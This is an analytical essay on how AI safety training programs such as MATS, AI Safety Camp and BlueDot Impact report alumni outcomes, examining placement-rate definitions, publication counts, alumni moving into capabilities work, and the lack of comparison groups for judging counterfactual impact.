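The best defence of success lists is that averages may be the wrong measure. People who run these programs sometimes expect the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to do more good than the other 12 combined. If they are right, a program that produced one excellent research organisation and 99 people who left the field could be worth far more than one that placed 80 people in ordinary jobs. A funder would then learn most of what they need from a list of top successes and very little from a headline rate. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, argues similarly in an endorsement quoted by Ellen that some projects will fail, but the successes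 can justify the program.

The camp's record of later grants gives this some support. Its projects went on to receive about $1.4 million. Of the roughly 100 projects in the first nine editions, only 11 appear on the list of grants, and three of those received about 83 percent of the money. The grants are at least as concentrated as the defence requires, though they measure what funders believed rather than what the research achieved. Ellen, a camp organiser, appears to lead one of the three projects, which received $305,000, so a donor might not regard it as an alumni success.

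A list of successes leaves out how many people a program trained and how much it spent. Suppose two programs each list three excellent organisations, but one trained 100 people for $1 million and the other trained 1,000 people for $30 million. Their lists look equally good, even though the first program spent about $330,000 per organisation and the second spent $10 million.

Rare successes are also hard to predict. If one of 157 people founds an outstanding organisation, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 6,000 to one in 28. A funder deciding whether to pay for another 157 people could reasonably expect several such founders or none.

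The list also doesn't show whether alumni would have succeeded without the program. This information matters most for the most successful alumni, because the applicants most likely to found a good organisation often have the best alternatives. Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence, while Hoogland credits it with about a year's head start, but the two cases would look the same on a list of organisations founded by alumni.

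## What counts as working in AI safety

Even a program that hears from all its alumni, including dropouts, has to decide which of them work in AI safety. Many cases are unclear, and in the 2024 MATS survey, classifying them differently can change the headline rate by almost 30 percentage points.

### The two parts of the 78 percent

The 78 percent that MATS reported combines 35 people (49 percent) working or interning on AI alignment or control with 21 (29 percent) doing independent alignment research. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and control means preventing harm from systems that may not. Excluding the independent researchers would lower the figure to 49 percent.

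Someone with a year's grant, a research agenda and regular collaborators could honestly answer "independent research", but so could someone who had failed to find a job and was writing up old experiments between applications. MATS did not publish how many of the 21 people in this category had funding or worked full-time. If 11 did, a count that excluded the other 10 would be 46 of 72, or 64 percent.

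MATS also published some alumni's descriptions of their work. One alumnus was doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp and had recently finished another organisation's introductory fellowship. This person was clearly active in the field, but as a trainee. MATS doesn't say which category they chose.

The 49 percent figure has problems too. It includes interns, whose positions may last only a summer, and it may count some people twice. When a reader asked about safety jobs at the large AI companies, MATS replied that people in them generally chose "alignment/control" and that some also chose "AI capabilities", so the form seems to have allowed more than one answer. If anyone chose both alignment categories and MATS added the two percentages, it counted that person twice.

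MATS gave more detail about the 18 scholars it reached after its spring 2024 extension. MATS defined employment as any paid position, whether in a company, in academia or in another program. It listed three people as unemployed and, separately, six as independent researchers, so the six presumably had some income. The same 18 people produce very different rates:

| What counts | Scholars | Rate |
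|---|---|---|
| A job at a technical safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Full-time work on AI safety | 11 | 61% |
| At least some safety-related work | 15 | 83% |

The 6 percent figure is too strict for most purposes. Most of the other full-time people were independent researchers or PhD students, and a PhD on AI safety is a good outcome. The 83 percent figure is rather generous. Three scholars were unemployed and a fourth was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety, yet the figure excludes only three of the 18. At least one of those four must therefore count as doing safety work, either unpaid or alongside other work.

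### Papers, posts and side projects

Publication rates depend just as much on definitions. In the 2024 survey, 68 percent of respondents, or about 49 people, had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong (45 percent), a public forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety and doesn't require peer review. If the 45 percent refers to all respondents, 32 people had written such a post, and between 17 and 49 had published elsewhere, depending on how many did both.

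Some LessWrong posts contain serious research, and leaving them all out would be unfair to a field that publishes much of its early work there. The words "during or since" matter more, because a fellow who posted results in the tenth week of the program and never did research again counts towards the 68 percent.

MATS found that about 75 percent of its spring 2024 extension scholars had published in some form, including blog posts and code. In its summary, it wrote that 57 percent of this published work was accepted to a conference. If each scholar had published one piece, that would mean about 43 percent of scholars had work accepted. But further down, MATS wrote that 57 percent of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper.

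The unsigned *MATS fellow selection* allows a cleaner comparison because its publication figures look more orderly than its employment figures. Across the cohorts in its table, a total of about 68 of 106 respondents (64 percent) reported a publication since MATS and about 35 (33 percent) reported a paper at a top conference, so counting only top-conference papers roughly halves the rate.

AI Safety Camp's figures vary even more. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the evaluation that the camp commissioned, Holton and Yagudin reported that 17 of 24 survey respondents (71 percent) "work in AIS or have side projects in AIS", meaning AI safety. A side project could take up every weekend or a few evenings a year. Holton and Yagudin also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and counted them in several ways:

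| What counts | Participants | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any written work on AI or AI safety, including LessWrong posts | 67 of 101 | 66% |
| A publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% |
| A first such publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| A plausible change of career towards AI safety | 8 of 101 | 8% |

The lower two rows are attempts to measure what the camp changed, which is harder to measure than what the 71 percent covers. The upper two rows are closer to the 71 percent, but they include work on AI in general. A participant who wrote an ordinary machine-learning paper and never worked on safety again would count in both of the upper rows.

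### What a definition has to settle

A program that wants to publish a clear rate needs to decide several things:

- whether the employer or the person's actual task decides the matter
- how many hours a week are enough
- whether the work has to be paid
- whether management, recruiting and other support work counts
- whether alumni classify themselves or somebody else does it
- on what date, or how long after the program, it takes the count

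Some ordinary careers are hard to classify. The table shows how four possible rules would classify four invented alumni. The third rule uses the two categories behind MATS's 78 percent figure, and the fourth uses the wording of MATS's current rate, "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The entries are judgements, and a program could defend different ones.

| Alum | By employer | By task | MATS categories, 2024 | MATS wording, 2026 |
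|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at a frontier lab | Only if the lab counts as a safety organisation | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |
| PhD student with one safety paper and a thesis on something else | No | Part-time at most | Possibly, as independent research | Possibly |
| Founder of a for-profit safety company | Yes | Partly, since much of the job is sales and fundraising | Probably | Yes |
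| Government analyst working on AI policy | No | Yes | No obvious category | Unclear |

The security engineer might protect a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, from thieves. This keeps a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, and it also protects the company's most valuable product. MATS now trains people in this kind of security, so it can reasonably count them. But the current figure uses broader wording than the 2024 figure, which matters when comparing the two.

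Whether a PhD student counts as working in AI safety depends largely on when the program asks. One respondent in 2024 was a first-year graduate student at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. That person was clearly in the field at the time, but a doctorate takes several years and the topic can change. Another respondent was a postdoc who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. That person might well count as a success under the camp's "side projects" wording.

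Founders are hard to classify because companies change direction. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, whose profile appears on the MATS home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, co-founded a company that built automated tools for finding harmful behaviour in AI models. He is now founding another, WeaveMind, at the accelerator Seldon Lab. His profile doesn't describe what WeaveMind does, so a program that counts alumni by employer would have to find out, and then check again a year later.

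A definition can also be too narrow. One respondent to the 2024 survey planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government. That job doesn't fit well into either of the two categories in the 78 percent, so MATS may have undercounted people whom most funders would be glad to support.

A written definition doesn't settle what counts as AI safety work, but it lets readers see the rule and object to it. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* limits its subject to research that mainly studies the current kind of AI technology, with a preference for theory grounded in experiments. One reader objected that pure mathematics is as technical as anything. Under the paper's definition, some of the theorists at MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety institutes, would be borderline cases.

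### Categories that overlap or have no definition

In *MATS fellow selection*, the categories of AI safety organisation and frontier lab overlap well beyond the summer 2025 cohort. Across all cohorts, the employment table lists about 101 of the 106 respondents at a safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must appear in both columns.

Anthropic probably explains some of this. It is a frontier lab, but MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives it and MIRI as examples of alignment organisations, so someone who works there could fairly appear in both columns. Still, it is hard to believe that four out of five respondents worked at a frontier lab, especially when many had only just finished the program, so the table may also contain a coding error.

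Counting by employer either includes everyone at Anthropic, even people who sell its products, or excludes everyone there, even people who do only safety research. Clay's approach is better because it separates lab employees who were explicitly on safety teams from the rest. But Clay used no formal definition, so two careful people could classify the same 647 profiles and get noticeably different rates.

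BlueDot Impact's 25 percent figure uses an even vaguer category, "impactful roles," which it does not define. The phrase may include jobs in preventing pandemics, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. It might also include people who receive BlueDot's grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field.

BlueDot Impact's course page, *Technical AI Safety*, lists fellowships among the places its alumni go, along with safety teams at frontier labs and technical policy jobs. If a fellowship such as MATS counts as an impactful role, a BlueDot graduate can count as a success by entering another training program. In its study of the 2022 course, BlueDot counted people who worked on AI safety roughly full-time. That standard was much clearer, and readers would learn more from the 25 percent figure if BlueDot applied it again.

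### When the count takes place

The current 75 percent covers only alumni who graduated before 2026, not all 631 participants. MATS gave this limit in its August 2026 call for applications and refers to "pre-2026 alumni" on its application page, but leaves the limit out on its home page.

The older 80 percent figure was also limited, since in spring 2026 MATS applied it only to alumni who graduated before 2025. The fall from 80 to 75 percent coincided with adding everyone who graduated in 2025. If the older alumni were still at 80 percent and the two groups were the same size, the rate for 2025 graduates would be 70 percent. The fall could also reflect older alumni leaving the field. MATS could settle this by publishing the current rate for the pre-2025 group.

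The extension makes the date harder to choose. More than 80 percent of fellows who apply get 6 to 12 more months of funding from MATS, now at $7,680 a month. They are doing AI safety research during that time, but MATS is paying for it. A fellow who finished the main program in August 2025 and took a full year's extension would have been at or near its end when MATS published the 75 percent figure. MATS doesn't say whether it counts such a person as having "graduated before 2026". It has also launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, so the same question will come up with alumni who become residents.

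### Leading research and carrying it out

None of these employment rates distinguishes alumni who decide what a team should study from those who run experiments planned by others. In MATS's terms, as described by The Cognitive Revolution, "Connectors" define new research agendas and often found organisations, "Iterators" develop existing agendas through experiments, and "Amplifiers" help research teams grow. Neither the 2024 categories nor the current 75 percent figure separates these roles.

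Even independent researchers often aren't following their own plans. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, funders would rather have them contribute to a few established lines of work than invent new ones. An independent researcher may therefore be using a grant to test a former mentor's idea, while a junior employee at a small organisation has a good deal of freedom.

Carrying out someone else's plan is useful work, and employers have historically wanted Iterators most, but the field may now have a greater shortage of people who can supervise them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers able to mentor others was limiting how many people organisations could take on. Suppose two programs each place 75 of 100 alumni, but the first produces 15 people who can run a team and the second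 produces two. Their headline rates are the same, but a funder who accepts MATS's conclusion should strongly prefer the first program.

MATS has not published a count of team leads that would help with this comparison. Its home page profiles 13 alumni, and at least four of them lead a team or an organisation, including the head of a research team at the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS chose which alumni to profile, so these examples cannot be used to estimate the share of all its alumni who lead teams or organisations.

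It does publish a figure for founders, though the wording has changed several times:

| Source | Founder figure |
|---|---|
| MATS, call for its ninth program | 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups |
| MATS, first call for summer 2026 | Around 10% of alumni co-founded AI safety start-ups |
| MATS (2026), follow-up in January | Around 10% co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams |
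| MATS, call for winter 2027 | 10% co-founded active AI safety start-ups |

The January wording counts research teams inside universities and companies as well as start-ups, so it should produce a higher number than the others. Requiring the start-up to still be active should produce a lower one. But the figure is 10 percent every time. MATS may be rounding, or it may have reused an old number with new wording.

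Ten percent of the 446 fellows in the first summer 2026 call would be about 45 founders, and 10 percent of 631 would be about 63, yet MATS put the number of initiatives that alumni had founded at "30+" in both January and August. The newer founders may have joined with others or started organisations that MATS had not yet added. Without a list of names and dates, a reader can safely conclude only that a few dozen alumni have helped to found something.

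Even a reliable founder count would be a poor substitute for a count of research leaders. Some founders run companies and do little research, and many research leaders work in organisations they didn't found.

After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that mentors thought 41 percent of the scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team, and 16 percent could found a new safety organisation within a year. MATS reached 18 of this cohort's extension scholars about five months after the extension. One worked at a technical safety organisation and one had co-founded a new one. The mentors were judging ability rather than predicting careers, and some scholars preferred a PhD. But about 43 percent of respondents to the end-of-extension survey had named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice, so preference cannot explain the whole gap between the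 mentors' assessments and these outcomes.

### The case for a broad definition

The programs have good reasons to count more than paid research jobs as success. MATS's Ryan Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that people who start organisations and training programs multiply the work of others. By Kidd's figures, applications from prospective fellows grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people deployed in research grows only 1.25-fold. If those figures are right, someone who builds an organisation that employs ten researchers may do more for the field than an eleventh researcher would. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, as he is a founder and field-builder himself.

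Kidd makes a similar case for support roles. In an interview with Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, he called Amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of building the field. Amplifiers manage researchers or run technical programs, and may not write any papers. MATS has since opened a track for founders, field-builders and general managers, which it describes in *Founding and Field-Building*. A definition that counted only research would classify that track's successful alumni as failures.

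AI Safety Camp has an even wider range of aims. Its tenth edition included a project to expand PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development (AI Safety Camp, 2025). *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' funding appeal, describes an edition with projects ranging from the theory of rational agents to copyright lawsuits. Someone who leaves the camp and works on a lawsuit to slow down an AI company has done what the organisers hoped for, even if many researchers wouldn't call that work AI safety. Side projects are also a more natural result for the camp than for MATS, since camp participants continue their degrees or day jobs.

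A program can accept all of these arguments for counting more kinds of work and still publish the breakdown. MATS did so in 2024, so readers who distrusted the independent researchers could subtract that 29 percent. Its recruitment posts since then have not given the same split. The call for its ninth program gave a partial one, stating that the 80 percent included more than 200 people at organisations such as Anthropic, RAND and Redwood Research. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so even if all of them had graduated before 2025, at least 55 percent of the alumni it counted in the field had an employer of this kind. In the 2024 survey, the employed group was 35 of the 56 people counted, or 62 percent. The share may have risen since, because some of the 450 had not graduated before 2025, but readers can't tell unless MATS publishes how many had.

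## Alumni who went into capabilities work

Some alumni of AI safety programs go into capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Many people in AI safety believe that faster progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. If they are right, a program that trains someone who then does this work has done some harm, and a funder may want to count that person against the program.

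A headline placement rate leaves out the downside of alumni going into capabilities work. Suppose two programs each place 80 of their 100 alumni in AI safety. Both can report 80 percent, even if the remaining 20 from the first become teachers and accountants and the remaining 20 from the second join the teams that train frontier models.

Some movement into capabilities work is hard to avoid, since fellows learn to run experiments on large AI models and capabilities teams pay very well for the same skills. MATS, LASR Labs, Talos and BlueDot Impact all publish their current headline rates without saying how many alumni went into capabilities work. MATS published a figure in 2024 and later corrected it.

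### The 2024 correction

MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey, or five people, were "working/interning on AI capabilities". The corrected figure of 1.4 percent excludes two people who fell outside the report's scope and two who answered late. Including the two late respondents would raise it to 4.1 percent.

Each exclusion follows a reasonable rule, but the published figure of 1.4 percent includes only one of the five past MATS participants who said they were working on capabilities. A funder would learn more from "at least five people" than from the percentage about whether participants go into capabilities work at all.

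The 1.4 percent figure is also imprecise, since it represents one of 72 respondents. Earlier in 2024, MATS reported in its winter retrospective that 3.7 percent of surveyed alumni worked on capabilities, and that one of them had moved to safety projects as soon as possible. The differences between 1.4, 3.7 and 4.1 percent amount to two or three people. Even if the 72 respondents had been a random sample, one in 72 would be consistent with a true share as high as 7.5 percent.

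The corrected report still lists three alumni in capabilities work, including the two who answered late, and MATS includes the descriptions they gave of their work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, and improving it makes the model more capable. Another worked on both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third was working on start-ups to boost AI safety at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First. That sounds like safety work, and it isn't clear why this person chose the capabilities category.

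So only one of the three described a job that was clearly just capabilities work. MATS doesn't say which of them is the one respondent counted in the 1.4 percent. If it is the person at the incubator, the survey statistics include nobody working on pretraining.

### Eight to one

A much less favourable figure appeared in 2026, in a forum discussion about whether recruiting people into AI safety also speeds up AI development. A commenter wrote that MATS's "longitudinal" career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. The commenter was very probably Ryan Kidd of MATS, since the comment refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate from Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023).

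The corrected 2024 survey had 56 people in safety and one in capabilities. The 2026 ratio implies seven times as many people in capabilities per person in safety as that survey did.

As of early December 2026, MATS does not appear to have published the data behind the 8 to 1 ratio. In 2024 it promised to share the results of its separate search for alumni's employers. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which cohorts the ratio covers, when MATS made the count, or what it treated as a capabilities role.

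MATS repeated the 80 percent headline rate for pre-2025 graduates in a recruitment message for its autumn 2026 program. If the 8 to 1 ratio describes the same people, another 10 percent were in capabilities work. MATS mentioned the 10 percent who had co-founded start-ups but left out this group of roughly the same size, which some readers would consider a serious drawback of the program.

Different definitions probably explain part of the sevenfold gap. The comment refers to alumni "employed" in each kind of role, which may exclude the 21 independent researchers in the 2024 survey. Without them, the 2024 ratio falls to 35 to 1. Including the two late respondents who worked in capabilities lowers it to about 12 to 1, but that figure is too low because it leaves out late respondents who worked in safety.

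More complete tracing of alumni could explain much of the rest. If the roughly 85 alumni missing from the 2024 statistics were half as likely as respondents to work in safety, about 10 of them must have been in capabilities work for the true ratio to be 8 to 1. MATS already knew of two, and ten would be high but not absurd.

Later cohorts may also have sent more people into capabilities work. MATS has acknowledged that its mentors increasingly look for skill in carrying out research, usually in machine learning, rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. Some alumni whom MATS counted as working in safety in early 2024 may have changed jobs since then.

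MATS could check all of these explanations. A ratio for each cohort would show whether recent fellows differ, and a separate ratio for those who did not answer the 2024 survey would show how much the survey missed. Dated employment histories would show job changes. Outsiders could attempt some of this with Clay's LinkedIn dataset.

Clay roughly estimates that 80 percent of alumni across the nine fellowships work in AI safety and 4.5 percent (around 30 people) work at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

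| Count | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|
| MATS survey 2024, corrected | 56 to 1 |
| The same, without independent researchers | 35 to 1 |
| The same, with two late capabilities answers added | 12 to 1 |
| MATS survey 2024, before the correction | About 11 to 1 |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 18 to 1 |
| MATS career data, 2026 comment | 8 to 1 |

Clay's result is compatible with an 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities work for MATS alone. The nine fellowships include several for policy and one for journalism, which don't train people to build models. If 80 percent of the 218 MATS profiles were in safety and the ratio was 8 to 1, about 22 would be in capabilities work, and the other eight fellowships would account for the remaining eight people. But Clay's category doesn't match capabilities work exactly, because it would include a lab's lawyers and miss an engineer who trains models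 at a smaller company.

The 2025 alumni survey doesn't help identify alumni who went into capabilities work. The unsigned analysis of MATS data sorts employers into safety organisations, frontier labs, government and academia, but has no category for such work.

On the public evidence, 1.4 percent is probably too low for MATS alumni as a whole. A figure between 4 and 10 percent seems more likely, but the upper end depends on one sentence in a forum comment.

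### Whether a safety job at a frontier lab counts

Most of these counts treat a safety researcher at a frontier lab as a success, but some critics would count that placement against the program. One reader of Clay's post described the frontier labs as the companies "creating the risks", and wanted to know how many alumni worked at each lab and what they did there. In the 2026 discussion, a critic hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees. This critic judges programs largely by whether they put people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and doubts that lab staff can assess their own impact impartially when their jobs depend on the answer.

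The dispute also came up in 2024, after MATS reported that the three employers its winter scholars were most interested in were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who worked in AI policy thought that most scholars would do more good at government institutes, independent evaluators or new organisations, though they didn't call the lab jobs harmful. The commenter argued that frontier labs need MATS's help least because they are popular and can pay for the best people.

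A Google DeepMind employee, who admitted to an obvious bias, defended the scholars' preferences. The employee argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI should have an excellent alignment team, that some alignment research requires direct access to frontier models, and that lab teams are good places for inexperienced researchers to learn engineering. This defense covered only safety teams, and the employee agreed that sending scholars to capabilities teams would be bad.

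This defence is stronger if people hired for safety stay in safety. MATS shares the worry that young researchers at labs could lose their original motivation, and in 2024 it planned a workshop on lab safety culture. As reassurance, it cited mentors' ratings of scholars' commitment to reducing AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85 percent of scholars scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that a scholar was partly motivated by the risk but might abandon the work if it became too inconvenient.

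A critic objected that many of the mentors giving these ratings worked at frontier labs. MATS replied by breaking the ratings down by where the mentors worked, which is more informative than the average rating. Of the scholars who scored 5 or lower, 63 percent had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27 percent of those who scored higher. Lab mentors rated 78 percent of their scholars 6 or higher, compared with 90 percent for other mentors.

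MATS suggested two explanations, that lab mentors were stricter judges and that their scholars were less committed, and thought both were probably true. The critic found the second much more likely. On either view, the least committed scholars were disproportionately working with the mentors best placed to introduce them to a frontier lab. Nobody has published these ratings alongside the scholars' later jobs, although MATS presumably has the data to do so.

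Other critics think some alignment research is itself harmful. A method that makes today's models follow instructions also makes them more useful, so companies can sell more and build faster. If the method fails on systems much smarter than people, the research has brought the danger closer without solving it. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that a count of people "going into capabilities" should include those who do this kind of alignment work. The participant had once held an extreme version of this view but no longer did.

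Kidd discussed the same difficulty in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He described the field's main strategy as building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up capabilities research. He also acknowledged that a strong camp expects this to fail, because they think a system capable enough to help would already be dangerous. People who accept the strategy would clearly count an alumnus working on such a system as a success, but people who don't may think the work does harm.

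Another participant argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people working on extinction risk. Counting those companies would probably make the overall record of such efforts strongly negative. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that anyone who blames these efforts for the labs must also credit the efforts with the movement of people worried about AI risk. The grantmaker also expected future programs to speed up AI much less, now that so much other money and talent has entered the industry.

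Defenders of success lists argue that a few outstanding alumni can justify a whole program. A few alumni could also do enough harm to outweigh the good done by the rest. A funder who judges a program by its best organisations should therefore ask about its worst outcomes too, which are even harder to find in the published reports.

### Kidd's case for accepting some losses

Kidd's 2023 post replied to the charge that MATS brings people into AI who then advance capabilities. The reply combines several claims.

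Kidd's first point was that MATS expected most of its scholars to work in AI or machine learning even without the program. The median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. If this expectation is right, MATS adds few people to the AI workforce, but it may still change which jobs they get. Someone who would have improved product recommendations for a retailer might, with MATS on their résumé, join a pretraining team instead. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped with job applications, 38 percent mentioned credentials recognisable to employers, which are useful for both kinds of job.

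Kidd also argued that MATS attracts people who care about the risk and puts off those who don't. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety job boards, forums and chat groups. It paid much less than an industry internship, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, and required background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course.

In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of respondents said they would have attended without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month for the summer 2023 program. This is some evidence of strong motivation, though an ambitious person might also work unpaid for a valuable credential.

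Some of the filters seem to have weakened since. By 2026 MATS was also recruiting through a mailing list for researchers who work with language data. A fellow who attended the fourth and eighth programs recalled a compulsory AI safety course before the fourth but not the eighth. The fellow found most people at the eighth very concerned about extinction risk, but met some who seemed never to have thought much about it.

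In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional median scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation", and that safety had more easy discoveries left to make.

The estimate's weakness is that it is based on the median capabilities researcher. Two of the three alumni in the 2024 report worked on pretraining at Anthropic, which put them much closer to the work that worries people than a typical capabilities researcher. The estimate may be sensible for the whole industry but still understate the effect of the people MATS trains.

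Finally, Kidd argued that few scholars would go into capabilities work. Even one to five per cohort seemed "very unlikely" to him, and he thought the remaining scholars would far outweigh them. If 10 percent of a cohort the size of winter 2023–24 went into capabilities, as the 8 to 1 ratio suggests, that would be about six people, slightly above the range he thought unlikely. But by his estimate of relative impact, six capabilities researchers would offset the work of only about one safety researcher, so the remaining scholars would still far outweigh them.

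The exchange rate in the 2026 comment was much more favourable to MATS. The commenter now thought that one new safety researcher would offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they added that 10 "isn't crazy". They gave no reason for the change. One possible reason is the growth of the industry. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd writes that frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year after 2022. Three years of such growth would make them 8 to 27 times as large, so one extra employee would be a much smaller part of the total. However, that employee may also have far more computing power to work with, which would increase their effect on capabilities.

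Another participant defended the program with hypothetical numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. On this reasoning, a program helps whenever it sends fewer than 10 people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety.

However, a higher ratio of safety to capabilities researchers doesn't necessarily lower risk. In the example, safety research gains 50 percent more people, but capabilities research also gains 5 percent more and presumably moves faster. If safety researchers need a fixed number of years to solve the problem, the program may have increased the risk. A critic of a similar argument pointed out that even 10,000 safety researchers could fail to find a solution before 100 capabilities researchers built something lethal.

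### The result under different ratios

A simple formula shows how much depends on the exchange rate:

net benefit = S − h × C

S is the number of alumni in safety, C is the number in capabilities, and h is the number of safety researchers whose work one capabilities researcher cancels. The 2023 estimate of 5 to 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher puts h between 0.1 and 0.2, and the 2026 estimate of 100 puts it at 0.01. A pessimist who believes that one good engineer on a pretraining team undoes the work of 20 safety researchers might set h at 20.

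The table applies the formula to 100 alumni. The first count uses the shares from the corrected 2024 survey. The second combines the 80 percent headline rate with the 8 to 1 ratio.

| Value of h | 78 in safety, 1.4 in capabilities | 80 in safety, 10 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (2026 comment) | +78 | +80 |
| 0.2 (lower 2023 estimate) | +78 | +78 |
| 1 (equal and opposite) | +76 | +70 |
| 20 (pessimist) | +50 | −120 |
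| 100 (extreme pessimist) | −61 | −920 |

The sevenfold disagreement about the number of capabilities workers hardly affects the result under either of Kidd's exchange rates. The two counts lead to opposite conclusions only if h is between 8 and 56. A funder whose h falls in that range badly needs MATS's unpublished career data, which matters little to a funder who agrees with Kidd.

No outcome report measures h, and an alumni survey couldn't, because estimating h requires knowing how much each kind of researcher changes the probability of a catastrophe. The formula also attributes to the program all the good and harm its alumni do, including what they would have done without it.

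The dispute over how to classify lab jobs can also change the result. Suppose 20 of the 80 alumni counted as safety workers are on safety teams at frontier labs. A critic who counts them as capabilities workers gets 60 in safety and 30 in capabilities, or 2 to 1. By that count, the program would do net harm at any h above 2.

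## Outcomes without a comparison group

Even if a program traced all its alumni and found 80 percent working in AI safety, under a definition everyone accepted, a funder still wouldn't know how many would have entered the field without the program. Finding out requires a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. An audit of 17 programs in 2026 found none that had published one.

### From a placement rate to a cause

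It is easy to go straight from "most alumni work in AI safety" to "the program brought them into AI safety". Written out in full, the argument needs more than that:

1. Most alumni of the program work in AI safety.
2. Far fewer of these same people would work in it if the program had not existed.
3. Without them, their jobs would have stayed empty or gone to weaker candidates.
4. Therefore the program has made the field larger or better.

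Outcome reports are evidence that alumni work in AI safety, but selection effects make it hard to tell whether the program is the reason. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from whom a program admits rather than from what it does for them. A program that chooses people for their research experience and commitment to AI safety is choosing people who were likely to find work in the field anyway.

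In an invented example, 80 percent of a program's fellows end up in AI safety, compared with 25 percent of the applicants it rejected. If 65 percent of the fellows would have got there without the program, the gap of 55 points splits into two parts:

80 − 25 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 25)

Suppose 80% of a program's alumni work in AI safety, compared with 25% of rejected applicants, and 65% of the alumni would have done so without the program. The program then accounts for 15 points of the 55-point gap, and selection for the other 40. A good alumni survey can measure the 80%, and a follow-up of rejected applicants can measure the 25%, but the 65% has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. Tougher selection tends to raise both the 80% and the 65%, so a program can improve its headline rate by picking stronger applicants while making less difference to each of them.

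### Conversion, acceleration, better work and screening

A training program can have several kinds of effect, and a claim about each needs its own evidence. It can convert people, meaning that they enter AI safety when they otherwise would not have, or accelerate them, meaning that they enter sooner than they otherwise would have. It can also improve the work of people whose careers it doesn't change, or help employers tell good candidates from weak ones.

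| Claimed benefit | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Conversion | Years later, similar people who did not attend are still outside the field |
| Acceleration | Similar people who did not attend also entered the field, but later |
| Better work | Judges who don't know who attended rate the alumni's research more highly |
| Screening | Employers spend less on hiring, or make fewer bad hires, when fellows apply |

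A comparison at a single date can make acceleration look like conversion. If 80 percent of fellows and 50 percent of similar non-fellows work in the field after one year, the program seems to have converted 30 of every 100 fellows. If both groups are at 80 percent after four years, the program converted nobody and only helped some fellows enter the field sooner.

Getting people into the field sooner could still be worth a lot. If 100 people start six months earlier, that adds 50 years of work, while recruiting ten people who would not otherwise have joined, and who each stay for ten years, adds 100. But if only the next three years of work matter, the ten recruits add at most 30 years and the earlier starts still add 50. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have a good reason to care about acceleration.

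Screening is probably a large part of what fellowships do. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. They valued fellowships partly as long periods of observation. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. In MATS's 2025 survey, 21 alumni said a mentor's reference had helped them, according to the unsigned analysis.

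This is a benefit because better-informed employers make better hires. It also creates a disadvantage that no placement rate includes, because an applicant whom the program narrowly turned down now competes against an equally able fellow with a reference from a well-known researcher.

### Asking alumni what would have happened

Programs mostly estimate what would have happened without them by asking their alumni. In the 2024 survey, MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Ten percent said MATS had sped up publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months.

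The 78 percent can't refer to all 72 respondents, because that would be 56 people and only about 49 had published any alignment research. If MATS calculated the percentage from those 49, it represents 38 people, or 53 percent of all respondents. On that assumption, five people reported an acceleration of more than six months and seven reported one to six months. Four people, or 8 percent of the 49, said MATS had made the quality of their publication "much higher".

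These four percentages add up to 110, so some people seem to have chosen more than one answer. MATS asked about alumni's other achievements in a similar way and printed a few of the replies. One respondent, who had organised two conferences, reported that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and also that MATS had sped them up by both less than and more than six months. Perhaps the answers referred to different conferences. Either way, readers can't treat the people who reported a new publication and the people who reported a faster one as separate groups.

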